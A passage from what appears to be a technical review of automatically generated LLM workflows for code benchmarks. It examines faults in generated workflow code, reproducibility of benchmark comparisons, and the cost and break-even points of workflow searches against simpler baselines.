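return await custom([problem, best, result["solution"]], FIX_PROMPT)
```

The printed Test operator executes code through a function that takes only the solution and the name of the function to call. The problem text, which contains the new assertions, goes only into the prompt that asks the worker for a repair. Zhang and colleagues shortened the body of the execution function in their listing, so the assertions may reach it some other way, but the listing doesn't show how.

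On this reading, the workflow makes a call to generate extra tests but doesn't use them when the draft passes the benchmark's own visible test. When the draft fails, the workflow adds the tests' assertions to the problem statement, where the worker can't distinguish them from the real requirements. The assertions may also encode mistakes in the chosen solution, because the worker wrote them after reading it. The last call uses the original problem text, without the assertions.

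A builder can't detect this fault from the workflow's validation score, because a useless step lowers the score only through the noise it adds. To check for it, the builder can have the fake worker reply to the test-writing prompt with `assert False`. This workflow would still report a pass, which it couldn't do if it executed its generated tests. A more general check is to change one step's reply at a time and compare the later prompts and the returned answer. If none of them change on any validation problem, the step can be removed.

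A builder who connects the tests properly would also need a safeguard against wrong assertions, such as AlphaCodium's anchors.

### Prompts that carry over to the next problem

When a draft fails in FlowReasoner's traffic workflow, the worker writes an analysis, and the program adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The program does this by overwriting `prompt_custom.GENERATE_CODE_PROMPT`, a variable in the shared prompt module, so the change persists after the call ends.

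Within one problem, a programmer writing such a loop would mostly want this, because the prompt collects notes on what has gone wrong, although it leaves out the code they describe. But the notes also carry over to later runs in the same process. Unless FlowReasoner reloads the prompts between the three runs that measure a workflow's pass rate, the second run starts with the first run's notes and the third with notes from both. The three results are then not independent, and if the notes help, their average overstates what a fresh run would achieve.

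The damage would be worse in a task-level method, where one program handles every problem. Notes about traffic data and CSV columns would appear in the prompt for a string exercise, and the prompt would keep growing as more drafts failed. A problem's result would depend on which problems came before it, or on timing if the system runs several at once. This probably didn't affect FlowReasoner's scores, because it is a query-level method.

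The fix is to copy the prompt into a local variable at the start of the call and add the notes there. To find the fault, a few lines of Python can list every assignment to an attribute:

```python
def shared_writes(call_source):
    return [node.lineno for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(call_source))
            if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Store)]
```

An empty list doesn't prove that the workflow is clean, because a program can also change a shared list with `append`. A second check covers that case by sending one problem through the workflow twice, with a fake worker whose drafts fail. The first prompt should be identical in both runs.

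### What an ordinary dry run misses

Many builders would test a generated workflow by running it on an easy problem and looking at the answer. The table shows which of these faults this test would reveal if the worker solves the problem on its first attempt.

| Fault | Visible in a dry run on an easy problem? | Cheapest reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name or argument on the main path | yes | static check |
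| Undefined name in the repair branch | no | static check |
| Imagined test | no | forced failure with a wrong draft |
| Rewrite after a pass | only if the rewrite breaks the code | retest before return |
| Repair without the test result | no | forced failure with a marker |
| Text added to the code | yes, if the grader runs the answer | output check |
| Generated tests never executed | no | `assert False` as the generated test |
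| Overwritten prompt | no | static check, then two identical runs |

Static checks should come first because they need no execution. Checks with a fake worker take a fraction of a second per workflow, but they execute the workflow's own code and so need a sandbox. Both are fast enough for a query-level method to run on every problem.

### Rewording the request

All these checks examine a finished program, but the next request may produce a different one. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much generated workflows change when the request changes. They made five variants of the request for each of 1,255 tasks from six benchmarks. One variant adds harmless requirements, one is a paraphrase, and three contain random word changes at rates from 20% to 80%, with the critical parts of the task protected. They then compared the workflow generated from each variant with the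 one generated from the original.

Their first measure matches similar steps and finds the longest run of matched steps that appears in the same order in both workflows. If that run has length l, and the workflows have m and n steps, the score is the harmonic mean of l/m and l/n. For example, if the original workflow is draft, test, repair, choose and the variant is draft, choose, test, all three of the variant's steps have a match but only two are in order. The score is the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 2/4, or 0.57. The second measure does the same for dependencies, comparing which steps lead to which others, and gives 0.44 for this example.

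The table averages both measures over HumanEval and MBPP, calculated from the separate scores in *RobustFlow*. RobustFlow is the researchers' own trained generator.

| Change to the request | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Added requirements | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Light noise | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Moderate noise | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
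| Heavy noise | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Even with the same words and a temperature of 0, AFlow and ScoreFlow don't reproduce their own workflows (first row). On code, a paraphrase changes the workflow no more than repeating the same request does. Across all six benchmarks, which include question answering and mathematics, a paraphrase lowered the averages from 0.60 to 0.49 for AFlow and from 0.81 to 0.73 for ScoreFlow. Random noise clearly affects ScoreFlow. AFlow recovers under heavy noise, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it falls back on a generic template when the noise obscures the details.

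Workflows that vary between versions of the same request aren't necessarily worse. RobustFlow trains its generator to give every version the same workflow, chosen mainly for how well it solves the problem. On MBPP, the full method solved 81.9% of problems, with consistency scores of 0.88 and 0.85. Replacing its last training stage with ScoreFlow's preference method raised the solve rate to 86.8% but lowered consistency to 0.49 and 0.53. This version was the most accurate and least consistent of the five generators compared. It would still be the better choice for someone who only wants correct functions.

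Inconsistency still matters for testing, because a builder who inspects and approves one workflow from a query-level generator learns little about the next one it writes. With a task-level method, the builder can avoid this problem by saving the program that passed the checks and never regenerating it.

### Where these faults fit among known failures

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 397 agent failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub issues and pull requests into 65 types. It also labels each failure by workflow stage, such as planning or execution, and by capability, such as reasoning or *actuation* (carrying out actions like tool calls).

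Failures during iterative execution make up 77.3% of the GitHub records but 30.7% of those from papers. Broken external tools or interfaces account for 26.3% on GitHub and 2.8% in papers, and tool misuse accounts for 14.9% and 2.8%. The papers focus more on planning, perception and reasoning.

Some of the faults in the printed workflows fit clearly into this scheme. The `context` argument would be tool misuse during execution, which Li and colleagues illustrate with an agent that invents a wrong tool argument. They class repeated retrying without using the error message as a failure of self-regulation, and a repair step that never sees the test result has the same defect. Imagined tests are closer to the faulty verification and termination group in MAST, an earlier taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups that Cemri and colleagues drew from traces of multi-agent systems. Li and colleagues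 find that 63% of their GitHub records belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, though MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

These counts cover only the faults people report, as Li and colleagues caution. Faults such as an overwritten prompt or an unused test are probably more common than the counts suggest because, unlike crashes, they leave no error message for a developer to paste into an issue.

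Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, studied 307 failures from ten workflows built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users connect steps in a visual editor. People or the platforms designed these workflows, but one is a code generator with a retry loop, much like automatically generated workflows. It failed on 21 of 163 HumanEval problems in the researchers' own runs.

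The study defines the origin of a failure as the earliest step whose correction would have made the whole run succeed. In 32% of failures, the problem becomes visible at a different step, and in more than 10% the two steps are separated by over 40% of the workflow's length. Steps that call a model cause over half of the failures. Steps that control the flow cause the next largest share, and 45% of their failures surface at another step. Ordinary code steps cause few. This seems to contradict the GitHub evidence, but platform users mostly connect ready-made blocks, while a meta-agent that writes Python has many more chances to make a programming mistake.

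Ma and colleagues also tested an automatic way to find the step where a failure began. A model given the logs and the workflow's configuration identified the right step in 46.3% of cases. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when the system also replaced each suspect step's output with a corrected one and reran the workflow. This method should take less compute and be more reliable for short functions, because a reference solution can serve as the corrected draft and hidden tests on validation problems show clearly whether the rerun succeeded.

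A taxonomy of agent runs misses that faults in a generated workflow's code exist before the first run. Each one affects every problem that reaches the faulty line, whereas an agent's mistake occurs in a particular run. Workflow faults are therefore more harmful to overlook, but also easier to find.

### What built-in verification adds

Three systems build checks into the generation process. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MermaidFlow*, have the meta-agent write a graph in Mermaid, a plain-text language for diagrams, instead of Python. Each node has a type that fixes its inputs and outputs, and the search changes workflows only through edits that keep the types of connected nodes compatible. For example, it can insert a node v between a and b only if v accepts a's output type and b accepts v's output type. Zheng and colleagues show that if every edit keeps a valid graph valid, any sequence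 of edits does too. A language model still writes the new graphs and sometimes breaks the rules, so a checker rejects invalid graphs before the system translates the rest into Python.

The approach would exclude several of the faults above. An explanation couldn't go where the grader needs code if the two have different types, and a graph has no global prompt to overwrite. But type checks wouldn't catch an imagined test, which takes in a solution and returns a verdict, just as a real test does. The rules also exclude cycles, so a retry loop has to sit inside a ready-made operator such as Test. Zheng and colleagues report that the approach has higher success rates and reaches runnable workflows faster than code-based searches.

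*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) checks both the agents in a workflow and their outputs. It splits a task among specialised agents, each with a written contract for its inputs and outputs. Before the workflow runs, a static check confirms that each agent has the required interface and can start, and a model simulates the agent's behaviour on sample inputs. During the run, a verifier compares each output with the contract before passing it on. When an output fails, the system decides whether the fault lies in that agent, an earlier one or the division of the task, and repeats only the affected part. In the paper's example, a function should return true if any two numbers are closer than a threshold, but the code uses "at most" instead of "less than". The system reruns the agent that analysed the specification if it overlooked the strict inequality, or only the coding agent if the analysis was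 right and the coding agent ignored it.

With GPT-4o-mini throughout, Meta-Agent scored 96.0% on HumanEval and 84.6% on MBPP, each just over a percentage point above AFlow's published score. These are single runs, and the leads are about two problems on HumanEval and four on MBPP. The HumanEval score doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 131 test problems, so the test set may differ from AFlow's.

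Xu and Tai measured the effect of verification on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but not on code. Removing verification lowered the score from 82.7% to 75.6%, the largest drop from removing any one component. That was below the 78.5% scored by a plain chain-of-thought prompt, so on DROP the elaborate division of labour was worth having only with verification. The effect on code could be smaller or larger. In their example, the agent that verifies code passes or fails it by reading it, without running it. Executing the visible tests would probably help more.

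The third system, *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), works in a different field, building workflows for requests about finance, sports, travel and weather that require calls to online services. AFlow's operators include no such calls, so its workflows have a model make up what a service would return. FlowScout's workflows call the services. It accepts a candidate only if its tool steps can call real tools, its connections form an executable graph, and at least one complete path leads from the request to the answer. It also logs the input, output and any error of every step, and the meta-agent reads these logs before it edits the workflow.

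A model judged the final answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and FlowScout's workflows scored 0.74, against 0.62 for AFlow's and 0.63 for an ordinary agent. Over ten repeated runs, FlowScout's scores varied 28% less than AFlow's, relative to the average. Its workflows also cost at least 24% more to run than either alternative. The comparison can't separate the effects of the validity rule and the logs from the effect of having real tools, which probably matters most. For code, the equivalent is running a test instead of asking a model whether it would pass.

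## When a generated workflow beats a simpler method, and what it costs

A generated workflow can pass every check and still be a poor choice, because a simpler program may solve as many problems, or a better model may solve more for less money. Most papers lead with the gain over one plain call, which is the easiest comparison to win because the workflow makes more calls and often runs a test that the single call can't run.

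### Four comparisons to ask for

Anyone deciding whether to pay for a search should ask for four baselines, all with the same worker as the workflow.

| Baseline | What the workflow's lead over it measures |
|---|---|
| One call, with the visible test in the prompt | Everything the workflow does after the first draft |
| Several drafts and a vote, for about the same money | Anything beyond buying more samples |
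| A hand-written loop that drafts, runs the visible tests and repairs | What the search itself contributed |
| One conversation in which a single model plays all the roles | What separate calls contribute |

For code, the most important baseline is a hand-written loop that runs the code it writes, and papers usually leave it out. If a generated workflow beats a single call by ten points and a fifteen-line loop does too, the search hasn't improved on the loop. None of the hand-designed methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with AFlow runs the code it writes. *FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its 15 baselines include ReAct and Reflexion, two hand-written methods that can use outside feedback, but it's unclear from the descriptions whether either could run the visible tests.

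### One model playing all the roles

In most generated workflows, the drafter, reviewer and judge are the same model with different prompts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady et al., 2026) tested whether one conversation could replace the separate calls. The program keeps its control flow and tools, but at each step it appends the next role's instructions to the conversation, and the model answers with the whole conversation in its context.

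Running a workflow's steps in one conversation can save money because the model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed. Separate calls send the problem and the code again each time. If L_t is the input length at step t and ΔL_t is the length of the new part, separate calls process Σ L_t input tokens and the conversation processes Σ ΔL_t.

Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues also prove that one conversation can reproduce a workflow's behaviour exactly if each step sees the same text as it would in a separate call. Their experiments don't meet that condition, because the conversation keeps all the earlier text. For example, a model writing three drafts in one conversation can copy from the earlier drafts, which it couldn't do in separate calls. We therefore have to judge how well the method works from its scores, not from the proof.

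Each score below is an average of three runs with GPT-4o-mini as the worker. The costs cover the whole test set (131 HumanEval problems or 341 MBPP problems) and exclude the cost of the search.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | Cost, HumanEval | Cost, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.1 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Five answers and a vote | 89.8 | 71.9 | $0.103 | $0.177 |
| AFlow, separate calls | 90.1 | 78.8 | $0.198 | $0.393 |
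| AFlow, one conversation | 91.1 | 78.8 | $0.198 | $0.283 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 91.6 | 81.1 | $0.026 | $0.070 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1 | 81.4 | $0.020 | $0.063 |

Running AFlow's workflow in one conversation instead of separate calls left its MBPP score unchanged and cut the estimated cost by 28%, but saved nothing on HumanEval. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues counted every message once, as if rereading were free, so a provider that charges a reduced rate for cached text would bill more than they estimated. They measured running times only with Qwen3-8B on their own server, where using one conversation made almost no difference for AFlow (53.5 seconds per problem, against 55.0 with separate calls) and made OneFlow slightly slower (4.8 against 4.3). On this evidence, separate calls add no accuracy, and the main reason to merge them is simplicity.

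OneFlow, the search method from the same paper, is the more useful result. It follows AFlow's loop but scores each candidate by its accuracy minus a cost penalty, and adds a second meta-agent that tries to make each proposal cheaper. The workflow it found for MBPP beat AFlow's by 2.3 points at less than a fifth of the cost. That workflow generates an average of 196 tokens per problem, compared with 1,409 for AFlow's. Since 196 tokens is roughly one short function, it must usually submit its first draft and only occasionally do more work. It is probably similar to the hand-written loop missing from the comparison.

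The researchers also had AFlow build a workflow that uses two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored 87.0% on HumanEval, lower than AFlow's workflow for either model alone (90.1% and 90.8%). On MBPP it scored 80.0%, between the scores of the two single-model workflows. These results come from a single search, and the researchers still expect a well-designed mixture to help, for instance one that sends only hard problems to a strong model.

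### Searches that end in a vote

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the harshest assessment of generated workflows. It compared six automatic systems, including AFlow, ADAS and MaAS, with the simplest way to spend extra money, which is to sample five answers and take the majority. Its only coding benchmark was SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real repository bugs like those in SWE-Bench Verified. The costs of the automatic systems include the search.

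| Method | GPT-4o solved | Cost | GPT-5 solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20.0% | $26 | 43.9% | $15 |
| Five answers and a vote | 22.0% | $168 | 57.1% | $286 |
| DyLAN | 19.3% | $231 | 56.0% | $227 |
| MaAS | 12.2% | $36 | 32.7% | $95 |
| AFlow | 10.6% | $903 | 39.1% | $998 |
| ADAS | 9.0% | $104 | 27.2% | $125 |

With both models, AFlow, ADAS and MaAS solved fewer problems than a single plain answer. A better model could also serve as a fifth baseline, since one GPT-5 answer solved about twice as many problems as the best GPT-4o method, at the lowest cost in the table.

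The comparison put the automatic searches at a disadvantage, though. AFlow could use only three operators: a general-purpose call, a call that reasons step by step, and the ensemble. None of these runs tests, the step that helps most on code. ADAS got 10 rounds with GPT-4o and 5 with GPT-5 instead of its usual 30. The two baseline rows report the best score observed across the runs made for the different systems, which inflates their results. With GPT-5, the automatic systems cost between 0.3 and 3.5 times as much as the vote on this benchmark, below the paper's claim of up to ten times.

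AFlow's searches may also often settle on a vote because the short list of operators gives them little to choose from besides more prompts and more votes. Of the 14 final workflows that Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected, seven send the same prompt three times and use an ensemble step to choose one answer. Four of those seven scored below the five-answer vote. AFlow's published MBPP workflow begins the same way but then runs the visible test.

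Two of their other findings apply to ensemble steps in general. In MAS-Zero, where a verifier picks one of nine candidates, GPT-4o chose the first candidate in over 45% of cases and one of the last five in less than 15%. A builder can test an ensemble step for position bias by shuffling the candidates and seeing whether it picks the same code or the same position. In DyLAN, where agents with different roles discuss an answer, the GPT-5 agents agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions.

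Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that ADAS's validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The drop alone doesn't show that the search failed, because ADAS is meant to produce new designs rather than better ones, but luck would produce the same pattern.

They then wrote to the ADAS researchers to ask why the original paper showed steady progress on ARC. According to their account of the reply, Hu and colleagues had evaluated every candidate directly on the test set. In one passage they say the correspondence also confirmed that the published result was the highest of those scores, but in another they offer this only as a hypothesis. If the published result was the highest score, ADAS's 13.7% on ARC is the best of about 25 tries on 60 puzzles, and some of its lead over the best hand-written design, which scored 8.0%, comes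 from reporting the best test score.

The same paper contains good evidence that a workflow can greatly improve accuracy. The researchers built a task in which a model must read long tables of share prices, work out each investor's profit and find who reached a target first. They then wrote a workflow by hand in which one agent extracts the structure of the question, others look up prices and calculate, and ordinary Python runs the steps in parallel and compares the results. With GPT-5, this workflow solved 96.5% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for generating five answers and taking a vote, and cost only 16% more. AFlow's search reached 56.9% and cost nearly twice as much as the vote. GPT-4o gained nothing even from the hand-written workflow, because it kept making errors in lookup and arithmetic.

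### Gains on several workers

Builders of automatic systems, including recent systems with several workers, have reported better results on code. FlowMAS trains a small network that builds a workflow one operator (such as Test) or connection at a time. Training aims to make the chance of producing a workflow proportional to its reward, which is the score minus a penalty for cost. Partial workflows get extra reward for unfamiliar structures and for combining messages that complement each other.

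The table gives HumanEval and then MBPP scores, each an average of five trials.

| Worker | One call | AFlow | MaAS | FlowMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 / 67.1 | 65.1 / 72.9 | 62.7 / 73.4 | 69.6 / 75.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 / 71.2 | 89.6 / 81.0 | 92.2 / 81.4 | 94.4 / 83.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.8 / 73.3 | 92.6 / 83.5 | 92.4 / 83.1 | 94.8 / 87.1 |

Automatic methods do beat a single call on code. The AFlow and MaAS columns are more convincing evidence of this than the last column, because Wang, Liang and colleagues had no incentive to overstate their competitors' results. Both methods beat a single call with every worker on both benchmarks. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, who were also promoting a competing method, found that AFlow beat a single call on MBPP.

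The generated workflows also beat the hand-designed methods in this comparison. With GPT-4o-mini, DyLAN was the best hand-designed method, scoring 89.6% on HumanEval and 78.1% on MBPP, about five points behind FlowMAS on each. That lead is large enough to take seriously on MBPP, but on HumanEval it amounts to six problems.

Wang, Liang and colleagues also added 10 useless operators to the original 10, such as one that writes a story about the problem. With Llama as the worker, FlowMAS fell from 69.6% to 65.6% on HumanEval and AFlow fell from 65.1% to 58.8%, while AFlow's search used more than twice as many tokens. It is therefore worth taking some care to choose a short list of relevant operators before starting a search.

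Zhang and colleagues also argue that generated workflows let a cheap model replace an expensive one. They report that smaller models running AFlow's workflows outperformed GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of its cost. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini with a workflow scored 94.7%, one problem ahead of a single GPT-4o call at 93.9%. Matching GPT-4o at such a low cost is a better argument for workflows than the accuracy gain, but it holds only until a cheaper model of GPT-4o's quality comes out. The GPT-5 results on SWE-Bench Lite show how quickly a new model can overtake an older one that uses a workflow.

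Developers have also responded to complaints about how much compute searching takes. FlowMAS used 384,000 tokens for training on HumanEval with Llama, a sixteenth of what AFlow's search used. Luo and colleagues designed MetaFlow so that it wouldn't need a new search for each benchmark.

### The same baseline with different scores

Published comparisons depend on how well each team ran its baselines, and ADAS on MBPP is an extreme case. The worker model is GPT-4o-mini in three of these rows and probably in the FlowReasoner row too.

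| Reported by | One call | ADAS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 71.8 | 53.4 | −18.4 |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | 71.2 | 67.3 | −3.9 |
| The FlowReasoner experiments | 71.7 | 68.5 | −3.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 63.4 | 73.0 | +9.6 |

ADAS does very badly in some papers and is a clear improvement in others. Several causes could contribute. Each search writes different programs, but when searches of this kind were repeated, the test scores of the resulting designs had a standard deviation of three to five points, which is too little to explain a gap of 20. The teams may also have used different meta-agents or numbers of rounds; Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 30 rounds. ADAS has no ready-made operator for writing code, so its designs can return a function wrapped in explanation, and a strict grader would fail every such answer. Finally, a team that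 picks the design with the best test score will report a higher score than one that picks on validation problems.

AFlow's scores are steadier, but its advantage isn't. The next table collects six papers that ran both AFlow and a single call with GPT-4o-mini.

| Reported by | HumanEval, one call → AFlow | Gain | MBPP, one call → AFlow | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues | 89.1 → 90.1 | 1.0 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 6.2 |
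| Wang, Liang and colleagues | 86.3 → 89.6 | 3.3 | 71.2 → 81.0 | 9.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.0 → 94.7 | 7.7 | 71.8 → 83.4 | 11.6 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 90.1 → 92.9 | 2.8 | 69.5 → 82.9 | 13.4 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 82.8 → 90.6 | 7.8 | 64.8 → 83.2 | 18.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 80.2 → 91.6 | 11.4 | 63.4 → 83.9 | 20.5 |

AFlow's scores vary by about five points across papers on each benchmark, and single-call scores vary by more than nine. The papers with the lowest single-call scores report the largest gains. A careless setup probably hurts the single call more, because a workflow that runs a test can recover from a badly formatted answer or an unclear prompt. Readers can therefore check the single-call score before trusting a gain. GPT-4o-mini should solve about 70% of MBPP in one call, and a much lower score suggests a problem with the prompt or with the code that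 extracts the answer.

Token use varies even more than scores. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues measured about 4,700 tokens per HumanEval problem for AFlow's workflow with GPT-4o-mini. Wang, Liang and colleagues report a total for AFlow with Llama that works out to about 105,000 tokens per problem, or 21,000 if the total covers all five of their trials. The workflows and the models running them differ, so a claim that a new method uses fifteen times fewer tokens than AFlow means little unless it specifies the AFlow workflow.

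### When a search pays for itself

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, examined the economics of ADAS-style search. GPT-4o designed the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them, on four question-answering and mathematics benchmarks but not on code. They first compared three versions of the search that differed in what the meta-agent reads before it writes a new design: the full archive, as in ADAS; only the seven hand-written starting designs, so that every round was a fresh attempt; or the seven best designs found so far. The table gives test scores, averaged over three searches of 30 rounds.

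| Benchmark | Best starting design | Full archive | No past designs | Best seven only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta-agent the full archive of past designs gave worse results than showing it none, although most of that gap comes from MGSM, where scores varied by several points between searches. Showing it only the best designs gave no clear advantage over showing it none. So a search ought to beat a simple baseline in which the meta-agent writes 30 programs independently and the builder keeps the best one.

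El and colleagues also considered keeping several designs and choosing one for each question. The designs mostly succeeded on the same questions, which limits how much choosing could help. For 94% to 96% of the training questions, at least one of the 90 designs from three searches was correct, but two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, where 90 attempts include many lucky guesses.

Their cost calculation starts from a fixed design cost C₀, which covers writing and testing the candidates. Running the finished design costs c per problem. If it solves a share p of n problems, each correct answer costs

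(C₀ + n · c) / (n · p)

A baseline with no design cost pays c_b / p_b for each correct answer. Setting the two equal gives the number of problems after which the designed system is cheaper:

n* = C₀ / (c_b · p / p_b − c)

If the denominator is zero or negative, that point is never reached. The formula allows a design's running cost to rise only in proportion to its accuracy. On DROP, the designs written without the archive scored 72.6%, against 64.8% for the best starting design, so they could cost at most 12% more to run.

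The version of the search that ignored past designs broke even at about 15,000 problems on DROP and on MMLU, but never on MGSM or GPQA. The other two versions never broke even. Using the full archive was again the worst choice, because it led to the most expensive agents and its prompt grew with every round, which raised the price of each new design.

### A worked example for code

The same calculation can use the MBPP figures from the OneFlow study. Assuming GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, rates that reproduce the study's MBPP costs, AFlow's workflow costs $0.00115 per problem and OneFlow's costs $0.00021. The study doesn't report the cost of a single call, but a fifth of the cost of generating five answers and taking a vote gives an estimate of about $0.0001.

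An AFlow search on MBPP runs up to 20 workflows five times each on 86 validation problems. If every workflow costs as much per run as the winner, those 8,600 runs cost $9.90. If each of the 20 calls to the meta-agent reads 10,000 tokens at $3 per million and writes 2,000 at $15 per million, the calls add $1.20, bringing the search to about $11. I assume OneFlow's search costs the same.

| Method | Solved | Cost per problem | Running cost per correct answer |
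|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 72.6% | $0.00010 | $0.00014 |
| Five answers and a vote | 71.9% | $0.00052 | $0.00072 |
| OneFlow's workflow | 81.1% | $0.00021 | $0.00025 |
| AFlow's workflow | 78.8% | $0.00115 | $0.00146 |

By this measure, neither workflow ever matches a single call, even before counting the cost of the search. OneFlow's workflow matches the five-answer vote after about 29,000 problems.

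This measure treats a wrong answer as merely wasted money, which is reasonable when something can recognise a correct answer and the program can simply try again. El and colleagues say themselves that it suits tasks with strong verifiers. A wrong function that reaches a user costs far more than the tokens. If each additional solved problem is worth v, the break-even point becomes

n* = C₀ / (v · (p − p_b) − (c − c_b))

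| Value of one more solved problem | OneFlow against one call | AFlow against one call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 14,700 problems | never |
| 10 cents | 1,310 | 2,140 |
| $1 | 130 | 180 |

If a correct function is worth a dollar, either search recovers its cost within a couple of hundred problems. The choice of baseline matters much more than the token bill. If a hand-written loop solved 80% of MBPP for the same running cost as OneFlow's workflow, the search would add 1.1 points, and at a dollar per solved problem it would take 1,000 problems to recover $11. A test set of 341 problems is too small to confirm a 1.1-point gain.

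Labour costs don't clearly favour either method. Someone has to write the loop, and an hour of a programmer's time costs more than $11. But a search also needs a validation set, a sandbox and checks on its output.

### Whether the gains shrink as workers improve

On HumanEval, the gains shrink in percentage points, but they shrink much less as a share of the worker's failures. The table combines the FlowMAS results with AFlow's. All four AFlow workers use the workflow that AFlow found with GPT-4o-mini.

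| Worker | One call | With a workflow | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (FlowMAS) | 50.1 | 69.6 | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini (FlowMAS) | 86.3 | 94.4 | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini (AFlow) | 87.0 | 94.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 (AFlow) | 88.6 | 93.9 | 46% |
| Gemma-4-26B (FlowMAS) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AFlow) | 90.8 | 95.4 | 50% |
| GPT-4o (AFlow) | 93.9 | 96.2 | 38% |

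The workflows removed between 38% and 59% of the failures, with no clear trend as the worker improved. If that holds for a worker that solves 99% of HumanEval, a workflow would add about half a percentage point, less than one of the 131 test problems.

On MBPP, FlowMAS's gain grew from 8.5 points with Llama to 12.2 with GPT-4o-mini and 13.8 with Gemma, and the share of failures it removed rose from 26% to 52%. This is probably because a stronger worker is better at working out from a failed assertion what a vague task meant. Jwalapuram and colleagues saw something similar on a set of very hard mathematics problems, where automatic systems clearly beat the vote only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain seems to depend on how many problems remain unsolved and whether the workflow can give the worker new information about them.

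A better worker also changes which kind of workflow is worth running. AFlow's MBPP workflow makes at least three extra calls on every problem, even when the first draft is right. If the workflow removes half the failures, each additional success takes at least 21 extra calls with a worker that solves 72% of problems alone, 120 with one that solves 95%, and 600 with one that solves 99%. A loop that calls the worker again only after a failed test takes two extra calls per additional success, however good the worker is, if a repair succeeds half the time and the visible tests never reject correct code.

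## Generating orchestration code for repositories and terminal tasks

Like MBPP, SWE-bench Verified grades answers with tests, but its tasks are very different. Each of its 500 tasks is a real GitHub issue. The worker gets the issue in ordinary language and the whole repository, and has to find the faulty code and submit a patch. The issue rarely includes a test that a workflow could run, and the tests that decide the grade are hidden, so a workflow can use the repository's own tests mainly to check whether the patch broke something else. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as installing packages, configuring a service or training a model.

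Nobody can list the steps of a repository or terminal task in advance, so the worker usually runs as an autonomous agent, often for dozens of turns. A meta-agent therefore edits the harness around the worker. It can add a search tool, change how the harness shortens a long conversation, or require a check before the worker may stop.

Scoring a candidate also costs far more. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 16 harnesses per benchmark, five times each, on about 100 validation tasks, for a total of up to about 8,000 runs. AFlow's search on MBPP needs about as many runs and costs roughly $10 by the estimate in the previous section. One run of an evolved HarnessFlow harness cost about ten cents on average across six benchmarks, so 8,000 runs would cost around $800. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) lowers the search cost by picking the validation tasks that best separate the candidates.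 On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this cut the cost by 67–80% with similar results.

### AFlow and ADAS on repository bugs

The smallest change to the methods for short functions is to keep the pipeline fixed and search only its instructions. *RA-MoWE* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o-mini as the worker. Its pipeline locates the faulty code and then writes a repair, in about two model calls per problem. AFlow and ADAS could change only the policy, a text that tells the worker how to approach the bug, and compared candidates on 150 training problems. The table gives results on 200 other problems.

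| Method | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 40 |
| AFlow | 38 |
| ADAS | 40 |
| FlowReasoner, without its training | 41 |
| ScoreFlow, without its training | 42 |
| RA-MoWE, using only the issue text | 40 |
| RA-MoWE, using test outcomes | 49 |

The standard error at this score is nearly six problems, so the first six rows are indistinguishable. FlowReasoner's search ended with the policy it started with.

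RA-MoWE runs twelve hand-written policies on the training problems, groups the problems by which policies solve them, and assigns a policy to each group. The score in the last row was calculated by using the graded results of all twelve policies on each test problem to decide its group, so it isn't achievable on a new bug. In real use, a small model has to predict the group from the issue text, and it chose the plain policy for all 200 problems.

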